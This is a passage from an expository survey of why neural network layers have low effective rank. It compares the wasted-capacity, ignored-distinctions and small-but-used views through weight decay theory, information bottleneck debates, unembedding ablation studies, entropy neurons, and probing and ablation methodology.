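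This helps explain how useful features can go unlearned while dimensions are unused, a puzzle raised by superposition. In the toy models of superposition, features drop out because they compete for dimensions. Here, the third distinction disappears without any such competition. Because L does not depend on the layer's width, the distinction would disappear from a layer with a thousand spare dimensions just as it does from a layer with three.

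In a real network, the paths correspond to the singular directions of a product of two matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use the general form of the inequality:

‖ABᵀ‖∗ ≤ (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2

The left side is the nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values. The right side is half the sum of the squared weights. An attention head contains two such products, one of its query and key matrices and one of its value and output matrices, so weight decay can lower the rank of both. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found such low effective ranks in attention outputs, although the size of the effect in language models would have to be measured.

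Dropping weak directions can be useful. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a method that applies the nuclear-norm penalty directly and subtracts from the singular values, much as L is subtracted from s above. On image and text classification, networks trained this way were more robust to wrong labels than those trained with matched ordinary weight decay. Weak directions often reflect noise, so removing them helps on average, but the penalty treats a weak real signal the same as noise of equal size.

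Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, work out how such a loss unfolds over time in an idealized wide network. For one training example, with a representation of squared length k and a label of size y, their equation is

dk/dt = 2λky²/(λ + k)² − 2μk

Here λ is the penalty on the output weights and μ is the penalty on the representation. The first term makes the representation grow to the extent that it helps predict the label, and the second makes it shrink whether or not it helps. If y² is less than μλ, the second term always outweighs the first and k falls to zero. This is the same threshold as in the two-layer path, with L equal to √(μλ). A direction unrelated to the label has only the second term, so it decays exponentially and becomes small long before it disappears.

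For a network with C outputs, Li and Huang prove that every stable end state has rank at most C. The proof assumes that the penalty applies to the representation itself and that the earlier layers can produce any representation. They caution against using the exact spectrum to describe practical networks with batch normalization or attention.

A direction may also be empty because the network has not learned it yet. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) shows that two-layer linear networks with very small starting weights learn stronger signals first, with a delay proportional to 1/s for a signal of strength s. The signal of 0.2 would take fifteen times as long to appear as the signal of 3. Without weight decay it would eventually appear, but with L at 0.5 it never would. People who hold the wasted-capacity view point to this kind of slow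 growth, and a longer training run could in principle distinguish a direction the network has not yet learned from one it ignores.

Low rank can also arise without weight decay. Earlier work had proved that the weight matrices of deep linear networks approach rank one when they learn to separate two classes, a task that needs only one direction. In *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, Le and Jegelka (2022) extend a version of this result to nonlinear networks whose last few layers are linear. Neither proof requires a penalty on the weights. Le and Jegelka also show that the underlying argument fails in general for fully connected layers with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero.

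### Bottleneck rank

Adding layers makes weak distinctions relatively more expensive. If a linear network of depth d computes a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, …, the smallest possible sum of its squared weights is

d · Σ sᵢ^(2/d)

With two layers, this is twice the sum of the singular values, so a signal of 0.2 contributes a fifteenth as much as a signal of 3. With 20 layers, the weak signal contributes 0.85 per layer, about three quarters of the strong signal's 1.12. As the number of layers d grows, the contribution per layer of any nonzero signal approaches 1, and the total per layer approaches the rank.

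Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, looks for an equivalent in nonlinear networks. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which f = h ∘ g, where g turns the input into k numbers and h computes the output from those numbers alone. For example, if the correct output depends only on the largest of ten inputs, the bottleneck rank is 1, because a network can find the largest value first and ignore everything else.

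Jacot proves that in very deep, fully connected networks, the minimum cost per layer is at least the Jacobian rank and at most the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. He conjectures that the cost equals the bottleneck rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) derives similar limits for residual networks, in which each block adds to a running vector, as in a transformer.

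A follow-up paper, Jacot's *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), reports that nearly all the weight matrices in such a network have k singular values close to 1, with the rest close to zero. Under an added assumption about training, the representations in nearly all the layers are also approximately k-dimensional. Jacot interprets this as the network learning symmetries. If the right answer stays the same when the input changes in some way, the k-dimensional representation doesn't have to encode that change.

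The theory also implies that a deep network can ignore too much. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by giving each training point its own place on a line. In a deep enough network, this solution has nearly the smallest parameter norm, even if the true function has a higher rank. Jacot trained networks of increasing depth on artificial data with a true rank of 2. The rank of the middle layer fell step by step from 3 to 0 as depth increased, and training failed beyond 25 layers. But he never saw a network fit its data with too low a rank, whereas networks often kept more dimensions than they needed.

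### The dispute over compression

A more ambitious version of the view comes from information theory. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer retains what its input reveals about the correct label and as little else as possible. They stated this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the input, Y the label and T the layer's representation, the ideal layer minimizes

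I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets how much information about the label is worth relative to compression. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on small networks with twelve binary inputs, which allow 4,096 input patterns. The patterns fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group, so an ideal network would ignore differences within a group. They estimated the information in each layer by sorting every neuron's output into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label early in training, then lost information about the input for most of the remaining time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't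 overfit.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) traced the compression phase to the choice of activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs approach these limits and fall into the same few bins, so the estimated information falls. When Saxe and colleagues used ReLU, which has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared. They also found that tanh networks compressed even without randomness in the training steps, and that some networks performed well on new data without compressing.

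The objection applies to more than the choice of activation function. In a network without noise, the representation is an exact function of the input, and for continuous inputs the true mutual information between them is generally infinite. The estimate is finite only because it uses bins, which are not part of the network.

Later measurements are mixed. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) uses layers with real noise to avoid the problem of infinite information, and finds no clear large-scale compression phase. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* finds that common early-stopping rules usually end training before or just as compression begins,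 so it is doubtful that good performance depends on compression.

The view that networks ignore irrelevant distinctions does not depend on a separate compression phase, and one of the experiments by Saxe and colleagues supports it. They divided the input into a part that mattered for the task and a part that didn't. During training, information about the irrelevant part fell even though information about the whole input rose. This drop happened while the network was still learning the relevant part.

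### A classifier that discards nothing

If learning to classify means losing irrelevant distinctions, a network that cannot lose any should do badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one to find out. Their network splits its input into two halves, x and x̃, and each block computes

x′ = x̃ and x̃′ = x + F(x̃)

F can be any function, including one that destroys information, because x̃ passes through unchanged. Anyone who has the output can recompute F(x̃) and subtract it to recover x. Jacobsen and colleagues also replaced the usual steps that shrink a picture with a reversible rearrangement of its pixels. One can therefore reconstruct the picture from any layer before the final step, which averages over positions and projects the result onto the classes.

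On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, one version misclassified 24.7% of pictures, the same as a standard ResNet, but it had 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million. A second version with 29 million parameters misclassified 26.7%. A network can evidently classify well without erasing anything before its last step.

The i-RevNet result is less damaging to claims about effective rank. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the invertible network still moved pictures of the same class closer together, layer by layer, and that along many directions a tiny change in the representation corresponded to a large change in the picture. Shrinking a direction by a factor of 1,000 cuts its variance by a factor of a million, but it is reversible and loses no information. A layer can therefore have a very low effective rank and still contain all the information in its input. The result shows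 that a network doesn't have to erase distinctions, but a network might still ignore them by making them faint. It also doesn't show what happens in ordinary networks, which aren't guaranteed to be invertible. Experiments that train on CIFAR-10 with some of its classes merged address that more directly.

### What the view predicts

If unused dimensions are distinctions the network ignores, the number of used dimensions should follow the number of distinctions the task rewards. A collapsed classifier with 512 neurons in its last layer should use 9 dimensions for ten classes, 4 if the labels merge those classes into five, and 99 for a hundred classes. Making the layer ten times wider should not change these numbers.

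Finer labels should also bring back dimensions that went unused under coarser labels. In the two-layer example, the third distinction disappeared because its signal of 0.2 was below the threshold of 0.5. If new labels depended on it more and raised the signal to 1, it would return with a strength of 0.5. Weaker weight decay should have a similar effect. With L at 0.1, even the original signal would give the distinction a strength of 0.1. Filling the empty directions without changing what the task rewards should not improve performance on that task, whereas under the wasted-capacity view it should help somewhat.

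The trimmed networks of Garg and colleagues used more of their rank when the task had more classes or was broader, as predicted. The increase from ten classes to a hundred was far smaller than the predicted elevenfold rise from 9 dimensions to 99, but they measured weight matrices throughout the network, while the prediction concerns activations in the last layer.

This view has a harder time explaining the language models that Jha and Reagen widened. The training text stayed the same, so the distinctions worth making should have stayed the same too, but the entropy rank grew almost in proportion to the width. The participation ratio grew slowly, which fits the view better. The long tail of weak directions doesn't fit unless those directions contribute nothing to the output.

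## The view that low-variance dimensions are still in use

On the third view, a network may depend on a difference that is tiny compared with the others in the same layer, so the variance along a direction is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. People who hold the two earlier views disagree about why a direction has little variance, but on this view both groups are often wrong to assume that the network makes little use of it.

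The same problem is familiar in statistics. Suppose two share prices each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Their principal directions are their sum, with variance 1.99, and their difference, with variance 0.01. A trader who wants to know which price is higher needs only the difference, although it accounts for 0.5% of the total variance.

A direction in a neural network can be small because the activations vary little along it, or because the next weight matrix has a small singular value there, so that activity along it has little effect on the matrix's output. Only low variance makes a dimension unused in the sense defined earlier. Much of the best evidence for the third view concerns small singular values, which limits what we can conclude from it about unused dimensions.

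### Removing the strongest directions

One experiment does concern variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, mostly track how effective rank changes during training, but they also ran a small removal test. They found the directions of greatest variance in the representations of six open language models. Then they either removed the strongest directions or kept only those, and measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 0.25. These are the results for four of the models:

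| Model | Unchanged | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.318 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.326 | 0.199 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.155 |

OLMo-2-7B did just as well without its 50 strongest directions, but barely better than chance with only those 50. Li and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the whole spectrum.

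The comparison is uneven, however, because removing the top 50 of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,046, while keeping only the top 50 leaves 50. Any other set of 50 directions might have done just as badly on its own. A fairer test would have removed 50 weak or random directions, or kept 50 random ones, but Li and colleagues report no such control. Their results show that the top 50 directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for answering these questions. They don't show how many of the weaker directions a model needs, and a few hundred might be enough.

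SciQ is also an insensitive test, because a model's predictions can get much worse without changing which of four answers it ranks highest. With only ten directions, OLMo-2-7B scored well below chance. A model that had only lost information should score about 0.25, so this intervention seems to have pushed it towards wrong answers.

Even so, the table is evidence against treating variance as a measure of importance. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, and here the directions with the largest eigenvalues made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues' more gradual test also suggests that the low-variance directions matter, since the residual stream needed nearly all of its directions.

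### The directions that the unembedding amplifies least

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, ran a more controlled test at the end of the network, where no later layer can compensate for a change to the vector that the unembedding receives. The unembedding's singular values also give a natural measure of size, because moving the final vector one unit along a direction with singular value σ moves the logits a distance of σ.

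Xu sorted these directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The bottom band contains the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, which is 205 in Llama-3.1-8B. The other models were two Qwen3 models and seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Xu ran each model on 1,024 passages of web text and altered the final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. Xu replaced the part of the vector inside the bottom band with its average over 512 other passages. This removes whatever was distinctive about the passage in those directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For comparison, Xu did the same in random subspaces with equally many directions, then rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-band change so that a larger effect would not simply reflect a larger change.

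The bottom-band changes moved the logits less than the random ones in all ten models, as their small singular values imply, but on average they altered the models' predictions several times more. Xu measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence was 3.5 times as large under the bottom-band changes as under the random ones for Qwen3-8B, and 4.1 times as large for Qwen3-1.7B. Across the ten models, the bottom-band changes altered the most probable token in 25 to 48% of passages, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. They also made the predictions worse, raising the loss (the negative log probability of the token that actually came next) several times more than the random changes did.

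### Cup or glass

Xu explains this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___", where both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising both words' logits by the same amount does not change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between the two logits can.

Let δₜ be the change in the logit of token t, pₜ the token's probability before the change, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. After removing any shift common to all tokens, the squared distance that the logits move is

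D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens t and s. For small changes, the change in the prediction is approximately F, where

2F = Σ pₜpₛ (δₜ − δₛ)²

D and F are the same sum over token pairs with different weights. D weights every pair equally. Pythia's vocabulary has over a billion pairs, and almost all of them include a token that makes no sense in the sentence. F weights each pair by the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on pairs in which both tokens are plausible.

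Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. If the logit of "cup" rises by 0.5 and that of "glass" falls by 0.5, D is only 0.5, but the probability of "cup" rises to 73%. If instead the logits of a thousand absurd continuations all rise by 0.5, in a vocabulary of 50,000, D is about 245, almost five hundred times as large. If those tokens had a combined probability of 0.1%, it rises to less than 0.2%, and the prediction barely changes.

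A direction's singular value is therefore an average over the whole vocabulary. It is small if most tokens hardly differ along that direction, even if the two or three that are plausible in a given sentence differ a lot. For a change along a single direction, the singular value cancels out of the ratio:

F/D = ½ Varₚ(a)

Here a is the pattern of logit changes along the direction, scaled to unit length, and Varₚ is its probability-weighted variance across tokens. In most of the twenty bands, this ratio stayed within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rose steeply over the last few bands, and in the bottom band it was 12 to 38 times the random value in one set of runs.

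Xu then checked whether the most probable tokens differ along these directions. Each token has its own row in the unembedding, so Xu took the difference between two tokens' rows and measured the share of its squared length that lies in the bottom band. For a random direction, that share would average 5%. It was several times that for the two most probable tokens, and below 5% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

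Much of this comes from how common the tokens are. When Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to how often the model predicts them, their share was 7 to 11 times that of a random pair. The share for the two leading candidates in a particular passage was only about 1.3 to 1.6 times that of these common pairs. In the bottom band, the unembedding therefore seems mostly to separate common tokens from each other in general, with a smaller contribution from the particular passage.

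In another check, Xu took the bottom-band part of the vector from one passage and put it into another. He chose donor passages whose most probable token was the recipient's second most probable. In nine of the ten models, the transplant shifted the odds between the recipient's top two tokens towards the donor's top token, and did so more than random transplants of the same length. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was inconclusive. This is better evidence of use than deletion alone, because deletion can do damage simply by creating an unnatural vector.

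### A few passages account for most of the effect

The effect was very uneven across passages. In every model, the median passage lost about as much from the bottom-band change as from random changes. The tenth of passages with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess. A share above 100% means that the bottom-band change did less harm in total than the random ones across the remaining passages.

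The unevenness fits Xu's explanation. The excess loss was near zero or negative in passages where less than 5% of the difference between the leading candidates lay in the bottom band, and it rose when the share exceeded 5%. The bottom band therefore matters a great deal for the minority of predictions in which the leading candidates differ mainly along its directions, but is not especially important for the rest.

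The results also show that large directions matter. In nine of the ten models, deleting the top band raised the loss at least as much as deleting the bottom band. Deleting the top band raised it by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in those nine models, while deleting the bottom band raised it by 0.17 to 1.23 nats across all ten. An increase of one nat means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7. The top band affects the loss by moving the logits a long way, and the bottom band by moving them a short way in a direction that matters for the prediction.

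Xu also mentions two studies that seem to disagree. *HARP* (Hu et al., 2026) reported that removing the bottom directions preserved the ranking of the top tokens, and *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi et al., 2025) found task accuracy largely unchanged. Accuracy can stay the same while probabilities shift, which may explain the second result. To check the *HARP* result, Xu repeated the removal on Llama-3.1-8B with his own passages. The top token stayed the same in 47% of them, compared with 68% for random removals of the same length. Xu's test and *HARP*'s used different prompts and scoring, so the discrepancy may come from the choice of text.

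### Small in the weights but not in the activations

The directions that Xu studied are in use. He measured how much the activations vary along each band at two points shortly before the final vector. The bottom band contains 5% of the directions, but on average it accounted for 1.5 to 6.6 times that share of the variance. A researcher who measured the effective rank of these activations would count many of these directions as well used, although they would look spare to someone who looked only at the unembedding's singular values.

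Matching the lengths mattered because, in eight of the models, the bottom-band change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of an ordinary random one. In Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the logits slightly more than the unscaled random changes did. The claim that these directions barely move the logits applies to changes of equal length, and it need not hold when someone deletes the whole band. The singular values in the bottom band are not negligible either, since their mean square is 31 to 41% of the average over all directions.

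Xu's compression experiment shows that a direction's singular value can be a misleading measure of its importance to the prediction. He removed 5, 10 or 20% of the unembedding's directions, chosen in several ways, without retraining. Removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions, in every model and at every level. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. When he instead removed the directions with the smallest estimated effect on the prediction, the loss at 20% rose less than with random removal in all ten models.

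In most models, however, the best method used both the weights and the variance of the activations, and did not use token probabilities. So the singular value alone is a poor guide to what a model needs, but combined with activation variance it is a fairly good one. This makes Xu's results weaker evidence against the two earlier views, because both rest mainly on activations. Defenders of the wasted-capacity view can also partly explain the damage from compression, since some of it comes from removing the wrong directions.

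The argument about cups and glasses also applies to unused dimensions, because it holds whether a difference is small because of the weights or because of the activations. If two plausible tokens differ along a direction and the final vector varies slightly along it, that slight variation can decide which token scores higher. This doesn't show that many of a network's low-variance directions work this way, and Xu's bottom band can't be used to test that, because its variance is not low.

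### Entropy neurons

Some neurons affect the output through directions to which the unembedding barely responds. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, a small group named by earlier researchers, in the last feed-forward layer of several language models. Each neuron in this layer adds a multiple of its own output vector to the residual stream. The output vectors of entropy neurons are unusually long but have little direct effect on the choice of token.

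Such neurons are surprising because weight decay should shrink long output vectors unless they do something useful. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, roughly the last dozen of the unembedding's 768 singular values are close to zero. They call the corresponding directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within it.

The neurons act through layer normalization, a step just before the unembedding. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides the result by their standard deviation, and then applies some learned weights. The division means that lengthening the vector in one direction shrinks it in all the others. If the part of the vector that affects the logits has length r and the part in the null space has length n, the logits shrink by a factor of

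r / √(r² + n²)

when the two parts are perpendicular and have an average of zero. Take two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 2, so that the model gives the better one a probability of 88% and the other 12%. If r is 3 and the neurons add a null-space part with n equal to 4, the factor is 3/5. The difference falls to 1.2 and the better candidate's probability to 77%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

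To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They did this once with normalization working as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. For a hundred randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of these only a small part of the effect remained with the divisor fixed. According to Xu's account of the study, changes in the divisor explain about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40% in Pythia.

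Reducing confidence can be useful because a model trained on log probability is penalized heavily for being confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. Models become very confident on the second copy because they can predict each token from the first. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. On ordinary text, it slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong.

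Entropy neurons also make it harder to tell whether a network ignores a distinction. Interpretability researchers often hold the normalization divisor fixed to make a model easier to analyse. If they ablated the null space with the divisor fixed, the output would hardly change, and they might conclude that the network ignores that space. If the divisor were allowed to vary, the same ablation would change the model's confidence.

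In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from GPT-2 models. They replaced the standard deviation used as the divisor with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in a model whose divisor never changes. Ablating the three strongest of these neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization.

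Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Medium for as many steps with its normalization intact, and found that fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons considerably. Only removing normalization eliminated their effect. The model without normalization also became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

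GPT-2 Medium performed almost as well without this mechanism. On web text like that used for the fine-tuning, the model without normalization had a loss only 0.025 higher than the copy that kept it. A network can evidently use some directions and still perform almost as well without them if it is trained further. The same could be true of the vision transformers that Garg and colleagues trimmed and then fine-tuned.

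### Inside the network

Directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output also have a role in earlier layers. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Nicola Cancedda removed parts of the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models after one layer at a time. One of these parts was the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding, defined almost exactly as in Xu's experiments.

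Cancedda swapped this part of the stream in an experiment and concluded that its main role inside the network is to support attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from many heads, often when they have nothing relevant to retrieve. A signal that supports a sink has to reach later attention layers, but it doesn't need to influence the logits directly. Directions that the unembedding barely amplifies are well suited to this, because a strong signal there interferes little with the prediction.

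Cancedda also measured the effect of removing the band after the final layers, where few or no attention layers remain. There too, the loss rose more than when a random subspace with the same number of directions was removed. Xu regards this as the closest precedent for his own finding. He adds a comparison in which the removed components have equal length, which rules out that the band did more damage only because it contained more of the vector.

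The unembedding is only one matrix, and Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for a similar pattern in the weight matrices inside BERT, Pythia and Llama. They began with what a matrix looks like before training, when its entries are random. For a large random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, the singular values fall between

s(1 − √(m/n)) and s(1 + √(m/n))

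where s depends on the size of the entries. If the matrix is four times as long as it is wide, they range from 0.5s to 1.5s. Any singular value well outside this range after training is a sign that training changed the matrix there, and this applies to unusually small values as well as unusually large ones.

Staats and colleagues found both kinds. They then compared the matrix's singular directions with the principal directions of the activations entering it. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the directions with the largest and smallest singular values had an overlap of more than 0.5 with some principal direction of the activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Two unrelated sets of directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically give best matches of only around 0.1. Directions with intermediate singular values overlapped much less. In Pythia, the alignment for the smallest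 singular values appeared only late in training.

This shows that some of the smallest singular values are a product of learning, but they could have arisen in more than one way. The overlap does not measure how much the activations vary along the matching direction. If they vary a lot, an unusually small singular value means that the matrix has learned to suppress a strong signal, as expected if networks learn to ignore distinctions. But if the network had discarded the signal, setting the small singular value to zero should do little harm.

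Staats and colleagues report that removing small singular values harms a model in some cases. Doing so increased perplexity, and removing them after a model was fine-tuned for a task significantly reduced performance, even though they could appear unimportant before fine-tuning. According to Xu's summary, the smallest tenth of singular values can matter more than larger ones, depending on the type of matrix and on fine-tuning. Xu also cites an earlier experiment by Hsu and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Removing the smallest 10% of each layer's singular values reduced its performance as much as removing the second-largest 10%.

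### Dimensions that can go

Some small directions are not in use. The best evidence comes from attention outputs, where Wang and colleagues could drop most of the directions at one layer with almost no loss. They ranked directions by the size of the output along them. Proponents of the third view consider this measure a poor guide, but it worked well at that layer.

The results of Staats and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Of the matrices they examined, the attention-output projection stayed closest to its random starting state. In Pythia and Llama, its singular values remained within the range expected of a random matrix, and its directions showed no notable alignment with the activations. This projection is normally square, and the range for a square random matrix starts at zero. Such a matrix strongly weakens some directions by chance, before any training. Some low-variance directions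 in attention outputs may therefore be left over from the start of training, which would support the wasted-capacity view for this part of the network. Nobody has tested that link directly, and the weak directions of a matrix that looks random are not necessarily safe to remove.

People who think low-variance directions are still in use can point out that MLP outputs and the residual stream had almost no directions to spare in the same test. They can also point to Xu's experiments, where most of the excess damage fell on a tenth of the passages. If the small loss from trimming attention outputs is as uneven, a few predictions could depend heavily on directions that look expendable on average.

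## Tests that tell the views apart

All three views can explain the same spectrum, so measuring it more carefully will not show which is right. A small example shows why and which other measurements would help.

### Four networks with the same effective rank

Suppose every input has two attributes, A and B, each either +1 or −1, and a layer has three dimensions. Consider four trained networks:

- In Network 1's training data, B never varied. The layer produces the vector (A, 0, 0).
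- In Network 2's training data, B did vary, and an earlier layer separates its two values. This layer still produces (A, 0, 0).
- Network 3 produces (A, 0.01B, 0), but the next layer gives the second coordinate a weight of zero.
- Network 4 produces the same vectors as Network 3, and the next layer gives the second coordinate a weight of 100.

Network 1 has capacity that training never used, which is wasted only if B was worth representing. Network 2 has learned to discard a distinction, and Network 4 depends on one that is weakly represented. Network 3 is harder to classify, because its trace of B could be left over from initialization or could remain after the network learned to shrink it.

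Networks 3 and 4 have eigenvalues 1, 0.0001 and 0, which give a participation ratio of 1.0002. The ratio is exactly 1 for Networks 1 and 2, so all four networks score 1.000 to three decimals. The entropy rank computed from singular values is more sensitive and gives 1.06 for Networks 3 and 4. But no formula applied to the vectors can distinguish Network 3 from Network 4, because their vectors are identical.

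A probe for B succeeds every time in Networks 3 and 4 and does no better than guessing in Network 2. However, noise easily disrupts the probe. If the recorded vectors contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.01/0.1), or about 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On 100 test inputs, guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. If the noise comes only from the recording, Network 4 still uses B perfectly well, even though the probe barely detects it.

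Ablation distinguishes Network 4 from Network 3. Replacing the second coordinate with its average, zero, changes nothing in Network 3. In Network 4, it removes a signal of 100 × 0.01B, which is as strong as the signal from A if the next layer gives A a weight of 1.

| Network | Participation ratio | Probe for B | Removing the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Impossible, as B never varies | No effect |
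| 2 | 1.000 | 50% | No effect |
| 3 | 1.000 | 100% | No effect |
| 4 | 1.000 | 100% | Output loses B |

No measurement at this layer on the training data can distinguish Network 1 from Network 2. To tell them apart, a researcher needs inputs in which B varies, and an earlier layer or checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) that might show B before the network dropped it.

Even then, finding B in an earlier layer does not prove that the network learned to separate it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense never varied, just as B never varied for Network 1. On sentences of both tenses, a probe still recovered tense from these models with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came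 from word vectors already trained on other text. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. A fair comparison therefore includes probing the same network before training.

### What each view predicts

The same reasoning extends to real networks, where researchers can also retrain a model or change its size.

| Test | Wasted capacity | Ignored distinctions | Small but in use | What can mislead |
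|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the low-variance directions | Little beyond noise | Distinctions the task does not need are faint or missing here, clearer in an earlier layer | Distinctions the task needs are readable | The probe learns the task itself; noise hides a faint distinction |
| Ablate them and compare with random changes of equal length | No more harm than random | No more harm than random | More harm than random | Vectors go where they never naturally go; other directions hold copies |
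| Repeat the ablation on rare inputs | Still harmless | Still harmless | Severe harm on a few inputs | Averages; too few rare inputs |
| Train on finer labels | Some dimensions stay idle although using them would help | More dimensions come into use as the labels require them | No clear prediction | The distinction may have been there all along |
| Change the layer's width | Wider layers leave more useful room unfilled | The number of used dimensions stays the same | Layers cut down to the strongest directions do worse | Width also changes the number of parameters and what the network learns |
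| Time how fast the network relearns a distinction | No head start | A head start if an earlier layer still separates it | Available at once | Pretraining can give the same head start |

Ablation can support the third view, but it cannot separate wasted capacity from ignored distinctions, because it should have little effect in either case. Telling those two apart depends on evidence from earlier layers, checkpoints and retraining.

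### How probes mislead

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorize which word has which tag.

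A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success with the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-tag score.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task catches mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes seemed to find the colour of an object in the activations of six language models, but did at least as well on the control task. The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model.

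Negative results are even weaker evidence, because a failed probe rules out only one type of decoder. In the colour task, for example, no decoder in the study could recover the information, yet adding a suitable vector to the activations made most of the models perform the task.

Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay can keep a probe from memorizing, but it also penalizes the large weight a probe needs to read a faint distinction, such as a coordinate as small as 0.01B. Rescaling every direction to equal variance first removes this disadvantage but magnifies the noise.

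### How ablations mislead

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues combined the two tools on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to recognize a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

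A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, yet deleting that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. This is the situation in Network 3. Deleting coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while random deletions cut it only to 90%, so BERT was using that information, as Network 4 uses B. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

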